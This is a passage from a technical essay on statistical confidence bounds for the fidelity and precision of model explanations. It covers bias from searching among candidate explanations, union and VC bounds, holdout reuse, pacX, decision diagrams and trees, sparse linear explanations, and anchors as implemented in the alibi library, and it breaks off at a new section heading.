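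One remedy is to clip the loss at a maximum value, so that the bounds hold for the clipped average. Asiaee says this is often acceptable because extreme values may come from unnatural changes to the network's internal activity. That argument is weaker for ordinary inputs from D, where a huge loss may be the most important fact about g. The choice of bounded score can also affect the measured fidelity. In one of Asiaee's harsher tests, the same simplified network had a fidelity of 0.674 when the score only counted disagreements and 0.578 with a clipped KL divergence, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap.

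The analyst can also build a limit on the divergence into the explanation. If g mixes its prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution over a 50,000-word vocabulary, no word gets a probability below 1 in 5 million, and the divergence can't exceed ln(5,000,000), or about 15.4. The bounds then apply without clipping, but Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the range. An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence would need about 175,000 inputs, instead of 738 for a range of 1, so a variance-aware bound is almost necessary.

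A third option is to assume a limit on the variance of the loss but not on the loss itself. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) gives bounds of this kind that remain valid under early stopping. In one comparison, its method needed 246 samples to show that an average was above zero, while a simpler construction from fixed-sample intervals needed 880. Anyone using these bounds has to justify the assumed variance limit, and can't do so from a sample that missed the rare large losses.

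### Models with random outputs

Language models usually sample each word from the probabilities they compute, so the same input can produce different outputs. The bounds cover such a model only if every query uses new randomness. Returning a cached answer or reusing a random seed breaks this condition.

Bounding fidelity over D requires drawing new inputs rather than repeating one. Nazeri and colleagues apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to many answers to the same prompt, which is correct because they want the probability of harm on that prompt. In a test of fidelity, 299 agreeing answers to one review support a bound for that review only, not for D. If the number of queries is fixed, it is best to use each on a new input, because extra queries on the same input average out only the model's own randomness, not the differences between inputs.

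The settings that control the randomness are part of the frozen model, so a certificate for one setting doesn't apply to another. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, one language model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where a higher temperature means more random word choice.

Testers who query a random model are also likely to stop early. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples answers to one input until a confidence sequence shows that the error rate is above or below a permitted level. The idea is sound, but its margin, √(ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)), is too narrow to give a guarantee that holds at every n. Even if the tester checks only when the sample size doubles, the sum of the error probabilities allowed at those checks grows without limit. The closed-form margin from Howard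 and colleagues is somewhat wider and avoids this flaw.

Random outputs also set a minimum disagreement rate. If f calls a certain review positive 80% of the time, an explanation that predicts a single output must be wrong on at least 20% of queries for that review, so a measured disagreement of 20% would not indicate a flaw in g. The tester can estimate this minimum by querying f twice on each fresh input and measuring how often the two outputs differ. The minimum lies between half that rate and the full rate, by an inequality that Dasgupta and colleagues use for a related purpose.

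## When the explanation was chosen using data

The bounds so far assume that the analyst chose g before drawing the test inputs. But people usually find an explanation by trying many candidates on one sample of inputs and keeping the one that matches the model best. The chosen candidate's score on that sample is too high on average, because the search favours candidates that happen to match the model well on those particular inputs.

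Suppose an analyst has 1,000 worthless candidate explanations of the film-review classifier, each agreeing with f on exactly half of all reviews. The analyst tests them all on the same 100 reviews. A typical candidate will agree with f on about 50 of these, give or take 5. But if the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the thousand will agree on about 66. With 34 disagreements in 100, the exact binomial upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 43% at 95% confidence, below the true rate of 50%.

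The limit is below 50% for any candidate with 41 or fewer disagreements, and about 44 of the 1,000 candidates will have that few. The search is practically certain to return one of them, so a method that should fail at most 5% of the time almost always fails.

A larger sample reduces the bias. On 10,000 reviews, the best of the thousand would agree with f on about 51.6% of them. The bias is also smaller if the candidates are similar, since two rule lists that differ in one word make mostly the same mistakes. But an analyst rarely knows how similar the candidates' errors are, so there is no standard correction to subtract.

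### A new sample after the choice

The simplest remedy is to draw new inputs after choosing g. At ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 of them, however extensive the search was. By then g is fixed, and the new inputs are independent of it. The bound fails with probability at most δ for each g that the search might have returned, so it fails with probability at most δ overall. In the example, the winner would agree with f on only about half of the new reviews.

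This remedy doesn't require a list of the candidates, so it suits explanations that a person or a language model proposes, where nobody could list every alternative. An analyst with a fixed collection of reviews can get the same guarantee by setting some aside at random before looking at any of them. The new sample measures only the chosen explanation, so it can't show whether the search missed a much better one.

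### A bound that covers every candidate

The other remedy keeps the original sample and uses a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. Suppose there are K candidates, and the analyst fixes the list before drawing the sample. For each candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its observed disagreement rate p̂ is more than ε away from its true rate p. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound, so:

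Pr[ |p̂ − p| > ε for at least one candidate ] ≤ 2K · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

For K = 1,000 candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 2,120 inputs. The number grows with the logarithm of K, so a list a thousand times longer requires only about 1,382 more inputs.

| Candidates | K | Inputs for a bound on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation, fixed in advance | 1 | 738 |
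| A list of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,120 |
| A list of a million | 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
| Two-word rule lists, 10,000-word vocabulary | about 800 million | 4,838 |
| Ten-word sentences, 50,000-word vocabulary | about 10⁴⁷ | 22,378 |

The fourth row covers lists of the form used in the film-review example, with any two words and any output for each of the three rules. The last row covers every string of ten words as a possible explanation, given a fixed reader who turns each one into predictions.

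K has to count every explanation the search could have returned, not just those it tried. If a search evaluates only 200 two-word rule lists but uses each result to decide what to try next, different samples would have led it to different lists, so K is 800 million rather than 200.

For short lists, the two remedies cost about the same. An analyst with 2,120 reviews can use all of them to compare 1,000 candidates and rely on the union bound, or can search on 1,382 and test the winner on the other 738. For very large classes a new sample is much cheaper, but the union bound also shows how the winner compares with its rivals. Let ĝ be the candidate with the lowest observed disagreement rate and g* the one with the lowest true rate. If every observed rate is within ε of the true one, then

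p(ĝ) ≤ p̂(ĝ) + ε ≤ p̂(g*) + ε ≤ p(g*) + 2ε

so the winner is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate in the class.

The analyst can divide δ unequally among the candidates, as Langford's tutorial describes, provided the shares are fixed before seeing the sample. Candidates with larger shares get tighter bounds. If short explanations get larger shares, a five-word sentence can keep a tight bound even when the candidates include every ten-word sentence. The clean-sample rule, which applies when a candidate shows no disagreements, becomes K(1 − η)ⁿ ≤ δ for a class of K candidates. Ruling out a 5% disagreement rate then takes 194 inputs for 1,000 candidates, compared with 59 for one.

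### Infinite classes

Many explanations contain a number that can take any value, such as t in "f outputs negative if the share of negative words exceeds t". Because t has infinitely many possible values, the union bound doesn't apply directly. But on n reviews with different shares of negative words, these rules can produce only n + 1 different patterns of predictions. Rules with the same pattern have the same score on the sample, so the number of patterns can replace K.

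The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how fast this number grows. It is the largest number of inputs, d, on which the class can produce all 2ᵈ possible patterns of yes-or-no predictions. The threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label a review negative while labelling one with more negative words positive. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of patterns on n inputs is at most (en/d)ᵈ once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718, and this bound is far smaller than 2ⁿ when n is large.

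Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that

Pr[ |p̂ − p| > ε for at least one g in the class ] ≤ 4 · m(2n) · exp(−nε²/8)

where m(2n) is the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on 2n inputs. The complexity of the model f doesn't appear here either. Its outputs on the sample are fixed, so there are exactly as many patterns of agreement with f as there are patterns of predictions. The constants are poor, however. For the threshold rules at ε = δ = 0.05, this bound requires about 51,000 inputs, while testing one chosen threshold on a new sample requires 738. Later versions of the bound have better constants, but the gap remains large for richer classes.

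Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Give each sampled input a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and write ℓ(g, xᵢ) for the loss of g on xᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. The complexity is the average, over samples and signs, of the best match that any g achieves:

R = E[ max over g of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · ℓ(g, xᵢ) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss of every g in the class is at most its observed average plus 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the 1,000 worthless candidates on 100 reviews, R is about 0.16, which is also how much the search inflated the winner's score. The 2R term in the bound is twice that amount. Unlike the VC dimension, R depends on the input distribution and applies to bounded losses as well as yes-or-no disagreement.

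### Consulting the same holdout repeatedly

A holdout is a sample that the analyst sets aside for the final test. If the explanation fails, the analyst may be tempted to revise it and run the same test again. After enough rounds, the analyst has in effect used the holdout to choose the explanation.

Suppose the holdout has 1,000 reviews, and the analyst submits 1,000 rules that predict "positive" or "negative" at random. The tester reports each rule's score. The analyst reverses every rule that scored below one half and combines the rules into a majority vote. This vote agrees with f on about 79% of the holdout reviews but on 50% of new reviews, because it contains no information about f. For a list of 1,000 rules fixed in advance, the union bound would have limited the error to 0.073. It doesn't apply here because the analyst used the scores to construct the vote, and different scores could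 have led to any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

How much the guarantee weakens depends on how much the analyst learns from each test. If the tester reports only "pass" or "fail" and the analyst stops at the first pass, the second candidate is whatever the analyst would try after one failure, the third is whatever would follow two failures, and so on. This sequence doesn't depend on the holdout, so K is the number of rounds. With 20 rounds, 1,337 inputs are enough at ε = δ = 0.05, and the tester can reuse them in every round. This calculation no longer holds once the analyst sees the reviews on which the explanation failed. An analyst who adds each of them to the rules as an exception will soon have a perfect score on the holdout.

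In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to return more detailed scores. Their algorithm compares a candidate's score on the search data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the search-data score, so the analyst learns very little about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of candidates that can be tested grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of them show a large difference. This is most useful when inputs are scarce, as with records of a rare disease. Drawing new inputs is usually easier, because testing an explanation needs no human labels.

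### New test inputs in every round

A search that uses failed explanations to find better ones can still have a guarantee if it tests each new explanation on newly drawn inputs. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, built a tool called pacX that works this way. Its explanations are logical formulas, such as "has fins and does not breathe", that should be true of exactly the inputs the model assigns to a chosen class. The user can restrict the formula to a region of the input space.

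The tool alternates between two steps. A program synthesiser proposes a formula consistent with all the examples it has received so far. A verifier then draws random inputs and compares the formula's predictions with the model's outputs. If it finds a disagreement, it passes that input back to the synthesiser as a counterexample, and the next round begins. If it finds none, the search ends. In round i, the number of test inputs is

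(i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε, rounded up

With this many inputs, a formula with a disagreement rate of at least ε passes round i with probability at most δ/2ⁱ. These probabilities add up to less than δ over any number of rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees that if pacX stops, its formula has a disagreement rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds for any model and any class of formulas.

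At ε = δ = 0.05, the first round needs 74 inputs, and each later round needs about 14 more than the one before, so the hundredth would need 1,447. This growth comes from halving the permitted error probability every round. If round i were instead allowed an error probability of 6δ/(π²i²), as in the simplest confidence sequence, the hundredth round would need only 255 inputs.

A disagreement counts only if the input lies in the user's region, but ε is a share of all inputs from D. If the region contains 1% of D's probability, every formula passes at ε = 0.05, even one that is always wrong in the region. To get a useful guarantee for a small region, the tester has to draw inputs from D restricted to that region.

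Neider and Ghosh first tried pacX on a small decision tree that classifies an animal as a fish or not from two of 16 features. The tool recovered the tree's rule in about 0.42 seconds. The verifier tested 130 random inputs on average, the number the formula gives for the fifth round. This shows that the procedure works, but the tree was simple enough to read directly.

The results on neural networks were much weaker. Neider and Ghosh trained networks on three standard data sets and asked for explanations of the region around a given input, with a limit of 300 seconds. The tool ran out of time on all three and certified nothing. Its formulas at that point had accuracies of 0.69 on the Adult data set, 0.85 on Iris and 0.89 on Zoo. The synthesiser took up at least 96% of the running time, so the difficulty was finding a good short formula, not testing it.

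The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will stop. pacX does stop if the user's grammar allows only finitely many formulas, either returning one that passes or reporting that none fits. It also stops if a perfect formula exists and the synthesiser always proposes the smallest consistent formula under some fixed ordering. A network's behaviour may not match any short formula, so this second condition may not help.

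### Close to the best explanation, or close to the model

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, search a whole class of explanations and offer the user a choice. The explanations are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Each diagram has a correctness score, which is how often it agrees with the model on a sample, and an explainability score, which is higher for diagrams that are small and use features the user prefers. A diagram is Pareto-optimal if no other diagram scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. They translate the search into logical constraints and use a solver to find a diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores.

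One of their examples concerns a module that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera to follow a runway's centre line. Three of the Pareto-optimal diagrams had these scores:

| Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.61 | 0.95 |

The third diagram is optimal in the formal sense, and it mispredicts the module on 39% of the sample.

The statistical guarantee has the same limitation. For a class of K diagrams, Torfah and colleagues show that a sample of size 2 · ln(2K/δ)/ε² is enough for the diagram that best fits the sample to be within ε of the best in the class. This is the union bound with ε/2 in place of ε, because the chain of inequalities above uses the margin twice. They point out that a diagram close to the best in the class may still be far from the model, depending on the class. If the best single-word rule for a film-review classifier has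 a fidelity of 60%, a search that is certain to find a near-optimal rule may return one with a fidelity of 59%.

The two kinds of closeness coincide only if the class contains a diagram that matches the model exactly. Learning theorists call this the realizability assumption, and it reduces the required sample size to ln(K/δ)/ε. Torfah and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments, with ε = δ = 0.05. They used 333 samples for the aircraft module, 365 for a neural network that approves bank loans and 338 for a network that predicts whether a theorem prover will succeed. The 333 samples imply a class of roughly 850,000 diagrams. Without realizability, the same guarantee for that class would need about 13,900 samples.

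If the class contains a perfect diagram, that diagram agrees with the model on every sampled input, so a search that finds no such diagram shows that the assumption is false. Even without the assumption, any diagram that matches the model on all 333 inputs in the smaller sample has a disagreement rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker for a diagram with some disagreements. If the search returns a diagram that disagrees on 20 of the 333 inputs it was chosen on, the certified fidelity is about 84%, using an exact binomial limit that allows for all 850,000 candidates. With 20 disagreements on 333 new inputs, it would be 91%.

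A new sample can also be used to test a short list of explanations. The searches on the aircraft and loan models each found seven Pareto-optimal pairs of scores at these settings. To bound the fidelity of all seven diagrams within 0.05 at 95% confidence, a tester needs 1,127 new inputs. The bounds hold for all seven together, so the user can then choose any of them.

### Decision trees with some errors allowed

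A search rarely finds an explanation that fits its sample perfectly. Ozaki and colleagues therefore prove a bound for decision trees that make up to k mistakes on the sample used to build them. For a finite class H of trees, the sample size is

m ≥ (1/ε) · [ ln( |H| · (k + 1) · ε¹⁻ᵏ / δ ) + k ] + k

and m must also be at least k/ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every tree in H with at most k mistakes on the sample then has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. They assume realizability, but the argument for this claim doesn't use it. It shows only that no bad tree is likely to look good. Realizability ensures that the class contains a tree that passes.

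When k = 0, the formula gives a smaller sample size than the standard ln(|H|/δ)/ε. The difference arises because the proof treats εʲ as at most ε for every j from 0 to k, which is false for j = 0. For small ε, this error could make the sample far too small, but the sample is large enough at the settings used in the experiments. For trees with three internal nodes, Ozaki and colleagues take the size of the class to be 3²² and calculate a sample size of 124 at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The probability that any bad tree fits all 124 inputs is then at most 3²² × 0.8¹²⁴, or about 0.03, which is well below 0.1.

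They applied the method to four language models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. Each input was a sentence without its first word, such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the tree had to predict whether the model would choose "he" or "she". The sample sizes ranged from 124, for trees with three internal nodes and no mistakes allowed, to 546, for trees with 18 internal nodes and up to 15 mistakes. The trees met the zero-mistake limit for all four models only with 18 internal nodes. Occupation mattered most to the predictions, and the most frequent rule linked "nurse" to "she".

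The five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations combine into only 360 sentences, fewer than several of the sample sizes. Running each model once on all 360 would give the exact fidelity of any tree, with no ε or δ. The experiment shows that the calculation is practical, but the method is worth using only when there are too many inputs to enumerate. ε = 0.2 is also a loose standard, since a tree that meets it may still disagree with the model on one sentence in five.

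### Sparse linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give a guarantee for an infinite class of explanations. Each explanation is for one input x, described by d yes-or-no features coded as +1 and −1. It is a list of weights w, each between −1 and 1, with at most s of them nonzero. The weighted sum w·x must equal the model's output f(x), which also lies between −1 and 1. Test inputs come from a distribution around x that changes each feature independently. When the distribution's parameter σ is 0, all inputs are equally likely, and larger values make changes rarer.

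Koriche and colleagues distinguish two errors. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over inputs z from this distribution. The relevance error is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over only those z with the same weighted sum as x. For a classifier with outputs −1 and +1, the relevance error is one minus the precision of the rule "if w·z equals w·x, the output is f(x)". They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + exp(−σ))ˢ times the fidelity error. For s = 5 features, this factor is about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3.

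Their theorem uses Rademacher complexity to cover every allowed list of weights at once. If the number of samples is at least

((s + 1)⁴ / (4ε²)) · (16 · ln(2d) + ln(2/δ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every explanation in the class has a relevance error of at most (1 + exp(−σ))ˢ times the sum of its observed fidelity error and ε. The theorem makes no assumption about how the model works, and it doesn't require the class to contain a good explanation. If the class has none, the observed fidelity error will be large and the bound will reflect that.

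The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of d but with the fourth power of s. For s = 5, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.9 million, and with 10,000 features it would be about 5.3 million. Even with that many samples the guarantee is loose, because at σ = 1 the factor of 4.8 also multiplies ε, so the bound on the relevance error can't fall below 0.48. Koriche and colleagues call the constants conservative and report that much smaller samples work in practice. In their experiments, both of their search methods had lower relevance errors than LIME, though LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error because its formula doesn't have to reproduce f(x).

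Testing the chosen weights on new inputs takes far fewer samples. The relevance error is an average of values between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's one-sided bound gives a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence from 150 new inputs with the same weighted sum as x. At σ = 1 and s = 5, at least 21% of draws satisfy this condition, so collecting the inputs takes at most about 720 draws on average. The margin is 0.1 rather than 0.48 because the test measures the relevance error directly. The 2.9 million samples also give a bound for every other explanation in the class.

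The new sample also makes the choice of search method less important. Koriche and colleagues offer an exact solver, which can be slow, and a fast approximate algorithm. The fast algorithm's theoretical bound includes the best achievable fidelity error on the sample multiplied by more than 500 at σ = 1 and s = 5, although they report that the two methods' relevance errors rarely differ by more than a few hundredths. The 150 new inputs give the same margin for either method. For a neural network, deciding exactly whether given weights have a relevance error below some threshold is PP-hard, roughly as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Using the new inputs avoids that computation.

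## Anchor explanations: searching for a rule and bounding its precision

An anchor is an if-then rule built around a single input. If a sentiment classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the anchor might be "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the output is positive". Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2018 that finds such rules by querying the model. It is meant to ensure, with a stated confidence, that the rules it returns have high precision. The algorithm tests many rules on random inputs before choosing one, so the confidence depends on how well it corrects for testing that many.

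### What counts as an anchor

The precision of a rule depends on the distribution of inputs. The anchors algorithm uses a perturbation distribution Dₓ, which it creates by randomly altering the input x. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tabular data, it keeps the features named in the rule and takes the others from a row of the validation data. The resulting inputs may not resemble real ones.

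A rule A is a set of conditions that are all true of x. Its precision is

prec(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ], with z drawn from Dₓ among the inputs where A applies

and A is an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Since nobody can compute this precision exactly for an arbitrary model, they relax the requirement:

P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

As with any confidence level, the probability refers to the random samples, which here determine which rule the algorithm returns.

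Many rules may meet the requirement, including the useless one that fixes every word of the sentence. The algorithm therefore looks for the anchor with the largest coverage under Dₓ. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had looked for the shortest sufficiently precise rule, using Hoeffding's inequality to compare candidates.

### The search on a five-word sentence

This example reuses the sentence "This movie is not bad", with invented numbers. The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every sentence, and adds one word at a time. The five candidates in the first round are "this", "movie", "is", "not" and "bad".

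To test the candidate "not", the algorithm draws an altered sentence that keeps "not", runs the classifier and records whether the output is still positive. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice between candidates as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Each candidate is an arm with an unknown success rate, each test is a pull, and the aim is to find the best arm with few pulls. Giving every candidate the same number of tests would waste most of the tests on hopeless candidates.

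They use KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013. It puts a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision, based on this measure of how far a possible rate q is from the observed rate p̂:

kl(p̂, q) = p̂ · ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))

After N tests, the bounds are the smallest and largest q for which

N · kl(p̂, q) ≤ β

A larger β gives wider bounds. The open-source library alibi, maintained by the company Seldon, computes it as

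β = ln(405.5 · K · t¹·¹ / δ) + ln ln(405.5 · K · t¹·¹ / δ)

where K is the number of candidates and t counts the sampling rounds so far. The bounds therefore widen slightly each time the algorithm looks at the results.

Suppose that after 100 tests of each word, the model has kept the positive label 80 times for "not", 55 times for "bad" and at most 45 times for each of the other words. With K = 5, t = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is about 13.0, which gives a lower bound of 0.558 for "not" and an upper bound of 0.780 for "bad". The search stops sampling when the leading word's lower bound is no more than ε below the highest upper bound among the others. Here the gap is 0.222, which exceeds ε = 0.1, so "not" and "bad" need more tests, but the other three words do not. If both keep the same rates over another 100 tests each, the bounds become 0.629 and 0.724. The gap is then 0.095, so the search selects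 "not".

The second round extends "not" with each remaining word. Suppose "not" and "bad" together keep the positive label in 98 of 100 altered sentences, and this pair is the best candidate. The algorithm must then check whether the pair's precision reaches 0.95. For a sample size fixed in advance, β = ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0 is enough for a one-sided bound on a single rule, and it gives a lower bound of 0.925. This is too low, so the algorithm keeps drawing sentences that contain both words until the lower bound rises above τ or the upper bound falls below it. If the observed precision stays at 98%, this takes about 250 tests in total.

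The KL bound is never wider than the corresponding Hoeffding bound, and it is much tighter when precision is near 100%, as it is for good anchors. If all 100 altered sentences keep the label, the KL lower bound is 0.970, compared with 0.878 from Hoeffding's inequality. When a sample has no disagreements, the KL condition is the same as the clean-sample rule, so 59 tests are again enough to certify 95% precision at 95% confidence.

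The search described so far keeps one rule per round, so it can't undo a poor early choice. The full algorithm uses beam search, which keeps the B best candidates in each round and extends all of them. It also discards any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't increase coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues set B to 10. A five-word sentence has at most ten rules of any given length, so a beam of ten would keep them all. The bandit is useful for longer inputs, which can have more candidates than the beam can hold.

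### A near-best candidate may not be precise

The theorem behind KL-LUCB is about one round of the search. If A is the rule chosen in that round and A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, then

P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The theorem compares A only with the other candidates in the round. If the best two-word rule has a precision of 0.70, a rule with a precision of 0.60 still satisfies the theorem, so only the final check can show that the final rule reaches τ. Users of alibi can easily confuse τ with the paper's tolerance, ε, because the library calls the precision requirement "threshold" and the tolerance "tau".

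The confidence also falls over several rounds. If each choice is near-best with probability at least 0.95, the union bound gives only 75% confidence that all five choices in a five-round search are near-best. To keep 95% confidence over five rounds, the search could use δ = 0.01 in each. In the example, this takes only about 13% more tests, because the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to β, which rises from 13.0 to 14.7.

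Even five near-best choices don't guarantee a good final rule. Suppose a model has 12 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and outputs "positive" exactly when the first two features are equal. The rule that fixes those two features has precision 1 and coverage 25%. But every rule with one condition has precision 0.5, so all 12 candidates tie in the first round, and any choice satisfies the theorem. A search that keeps one rule will add features at random until it picks one of the two that matter, then find the other in the next round. On average it ends with about 5.3 conditions instead of two, and a rule with five conditions covers only 3% of inputs. With a beam of ten, the search has only a 1 in 66 chance of missing both relevant features in the first round.

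A wrong choice during the search makes the returned rule longer than necessary and lowers its coverage. The rule is still precise, provided the final check works.

### What the final check certifies

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the final check as sampling until the bounds are clearly above or below τ, but they don't say how the bounds should allow for repeated looks at the results. If the confidence level stays the same at every look, the check has the same flaw as the method of the tester who extended a sample from 59 reviews to 93 and then 124. Either a confidence sequence or a β that grows with the number of looks, like the one used inside each round, would avoid this flaw.

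The alibi library builds on the code that Ribeiro and colleagues released, but its default settings are looser than those in the paper. The values in the table come from Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*, a reference page for the version that explains tabular data in parallel, except the slack in the last row, which comes from the library's source code.

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Seldon's defaults |
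|---|---|---|
| Required precision (τ) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance when choosing candidates (ε) | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Beam width | 10 | 1 |
| Slack in the final check | none | 0.05 |

The slack, a parameter called epsilon_stop, has the largest effect on the guarantee. The code accepts a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. A user who asks for 95% precision can therefore get a lower bound just over 90%. In the example, the rule with 98 successes in 100 would pass immediately, because its lower bound of 0.925 is above 0.90.

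Suppose a rule reaches the check with 100 samples and alibi's defaults apply. The code draws further samples in batches of 100 if it needs them. An exact binomial calculation gives these chances of passing:

| True precision | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 94% | 35% |
| 93% | 20% |
| 90% | 2.6% |

So rules that fall slightly short of 95% pass fairly often, while a rule at 90% passes less often than the permitted 10%.

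The slack does help with repeated checks. β in the final check doesn't grow as samples accumulate, which would be unsafe if sampling could continue indefinitely. But once a rule has 138 samples, any observed precision of 95% or more puts the lower bound above 90%, and the code accepts the rule. At the default threshold, the code also drops a rule as soon as its observed precision is below 95%. A rule that starts with 100 samples is therefore checked at most once more.

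The other weakness is that the check reuses the samples that helped the rule win its round, which favours lucky candidates, as the last section explained. If a search took the best of 12 rules after 100 tests each, and all 12 had a true precision of 90%, the winner would pass the check about 26% of the time instead of 2.6%. KL-LUCB makes this unlikely in practice. When candidates are nearly tied, it collects several hundred tests on the leaders before choosing, and by then a rule with 90% precision will rarely appear to have 95%. When one candidate is clearly ahead, luck has little to do with its win. However, this argument describes typical behaviour and doesn't prove that the guarantee holds with reused samples.

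The number of checks also matters. For a beam of width B and n features, the code divides δ in the final check by 1 + (B − 1)n, which is 109 for B = 10 and n = 12. A full search would make at most 111 checks, so the correction is almost large enough to cover all of them. With the default beam width of 1, the divisor is 1, so δ is not corrected even though the search still makes a check in every round. The practical risk is again smaller than the union bound, because rules from early rounds usually have precision far below 90% and almost never pass.

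If no candidate rule passes the check, alibi returns the most precise one it found, logs a warning and marks the search as unsuccessful. A program that ignores the success flag will treat this uncertified rule as an anchor. The search can fail because alibi divides numerical features into bins. A rule that fixed every feature of x at its exact value should have a precision of 1, but a condition in alibi might only require someone's age to be between 28 and 37. If the model's output changes within that range, even the longest rule may be too imprecise.

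The opposite can happen with a model that nearly always gives the same output. The library first tests the empty rule, this time without slack, and returns it if the lower bound on its precision is above τ. A fraud detector that outputs "no fraud" on 99% of altered inputs will get an empty anchor for most of its "no fraud" decisions. This is correct, since no feature has to stay fixed for the output to stay the same.

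The simplest way to get the full guarantee is to take the rule that the search returns and test it on newly drawn altered inputs. The guarantee then no longer depends on the slack, the repeated looks, the reused samples or the beam width. A claim of 95% precision at 95% confidence again needs only 59 new inputs if none shows a disagreement. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) estimates that an anchor search takes thousands of model queries, so the extra test adds little. A user who searches again whenever a rule fails this test has to divide δ among the attempts.

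### Precision and coverage on held-out data

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular data sets. The tasks were to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year (adult), whether someone released from prison will be arrested again (rcdv) and whether a loan will go bad (lending). For each data set they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They found anchors for the validation inputs and measured how well those anchors predicted each model's outputs on a separate test set.

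Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in two ways. In the first, a simulated user applied each LIME formula to every test input. In the second, the user applied a formula only when it gave a probability above a threshold. They chose the threshold using the test set, so that LIME's average precision matched the anchors'.

| Data set and model | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME precision, applied everywhere | LIME coverage, with threshold |
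|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, logistic | 95.6% | 10.7% | 81.0% | 21.6% |
| adult, trees | 96.2% | 9.7% | 81.0% | 20.2% |
| adult, network | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| rcdv, logistic | 95.8% | 6.8% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| rcdv, trees | 94.8% | 4.8% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| rcdv, network | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% | 1.5% |
| lending, logistic | 99.7% | 28.6% | 80.2% | 12.2% |
| lending, trees | 99.3% | 28.4% | 79.9% | 9.1% |
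| lending, network | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

On the test set, average anchor precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and it missed the 95% target in two of the nine cases. These two results don't contradict the guarantee, because it covers altered validation inputs and the test set contains real rows that the search never used.

However, the averages don't show whether individual anchors met the target. An average of 95.6% could mean that every anchor has about that precision, or that 80% of them have 99% precision and the rest have 82%. Under the guarantee, the share of anchors with precision below τ should be at most about δ. Testing this would require a precision estimate for each anchor, which is difficult to get when coverage is low. An anchor with 1.1% coverage applies to about 11 rows in a test set of 1,000, too few to distinguish 95% precision from 85%.

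With its threshold, LIME had higher coverage than anchors in five of the nine cases. A real user couldn't tune LIME this way, because the right thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and choosing them required the test results. The comparison shows that LIME formulas often support accurate predictions over a wider range of inputs than anchors cover, but don't specify where that range ends.

Coverage is lowest near a decision boundary. In one example, the model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine of the twelve possible conditions, including his country, race, age range, education and occupation. The rule may well be precise, but the reader learns little from it except that almost any change could flip the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be more useful in such cases.

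### Can people use anchors to predict a model?

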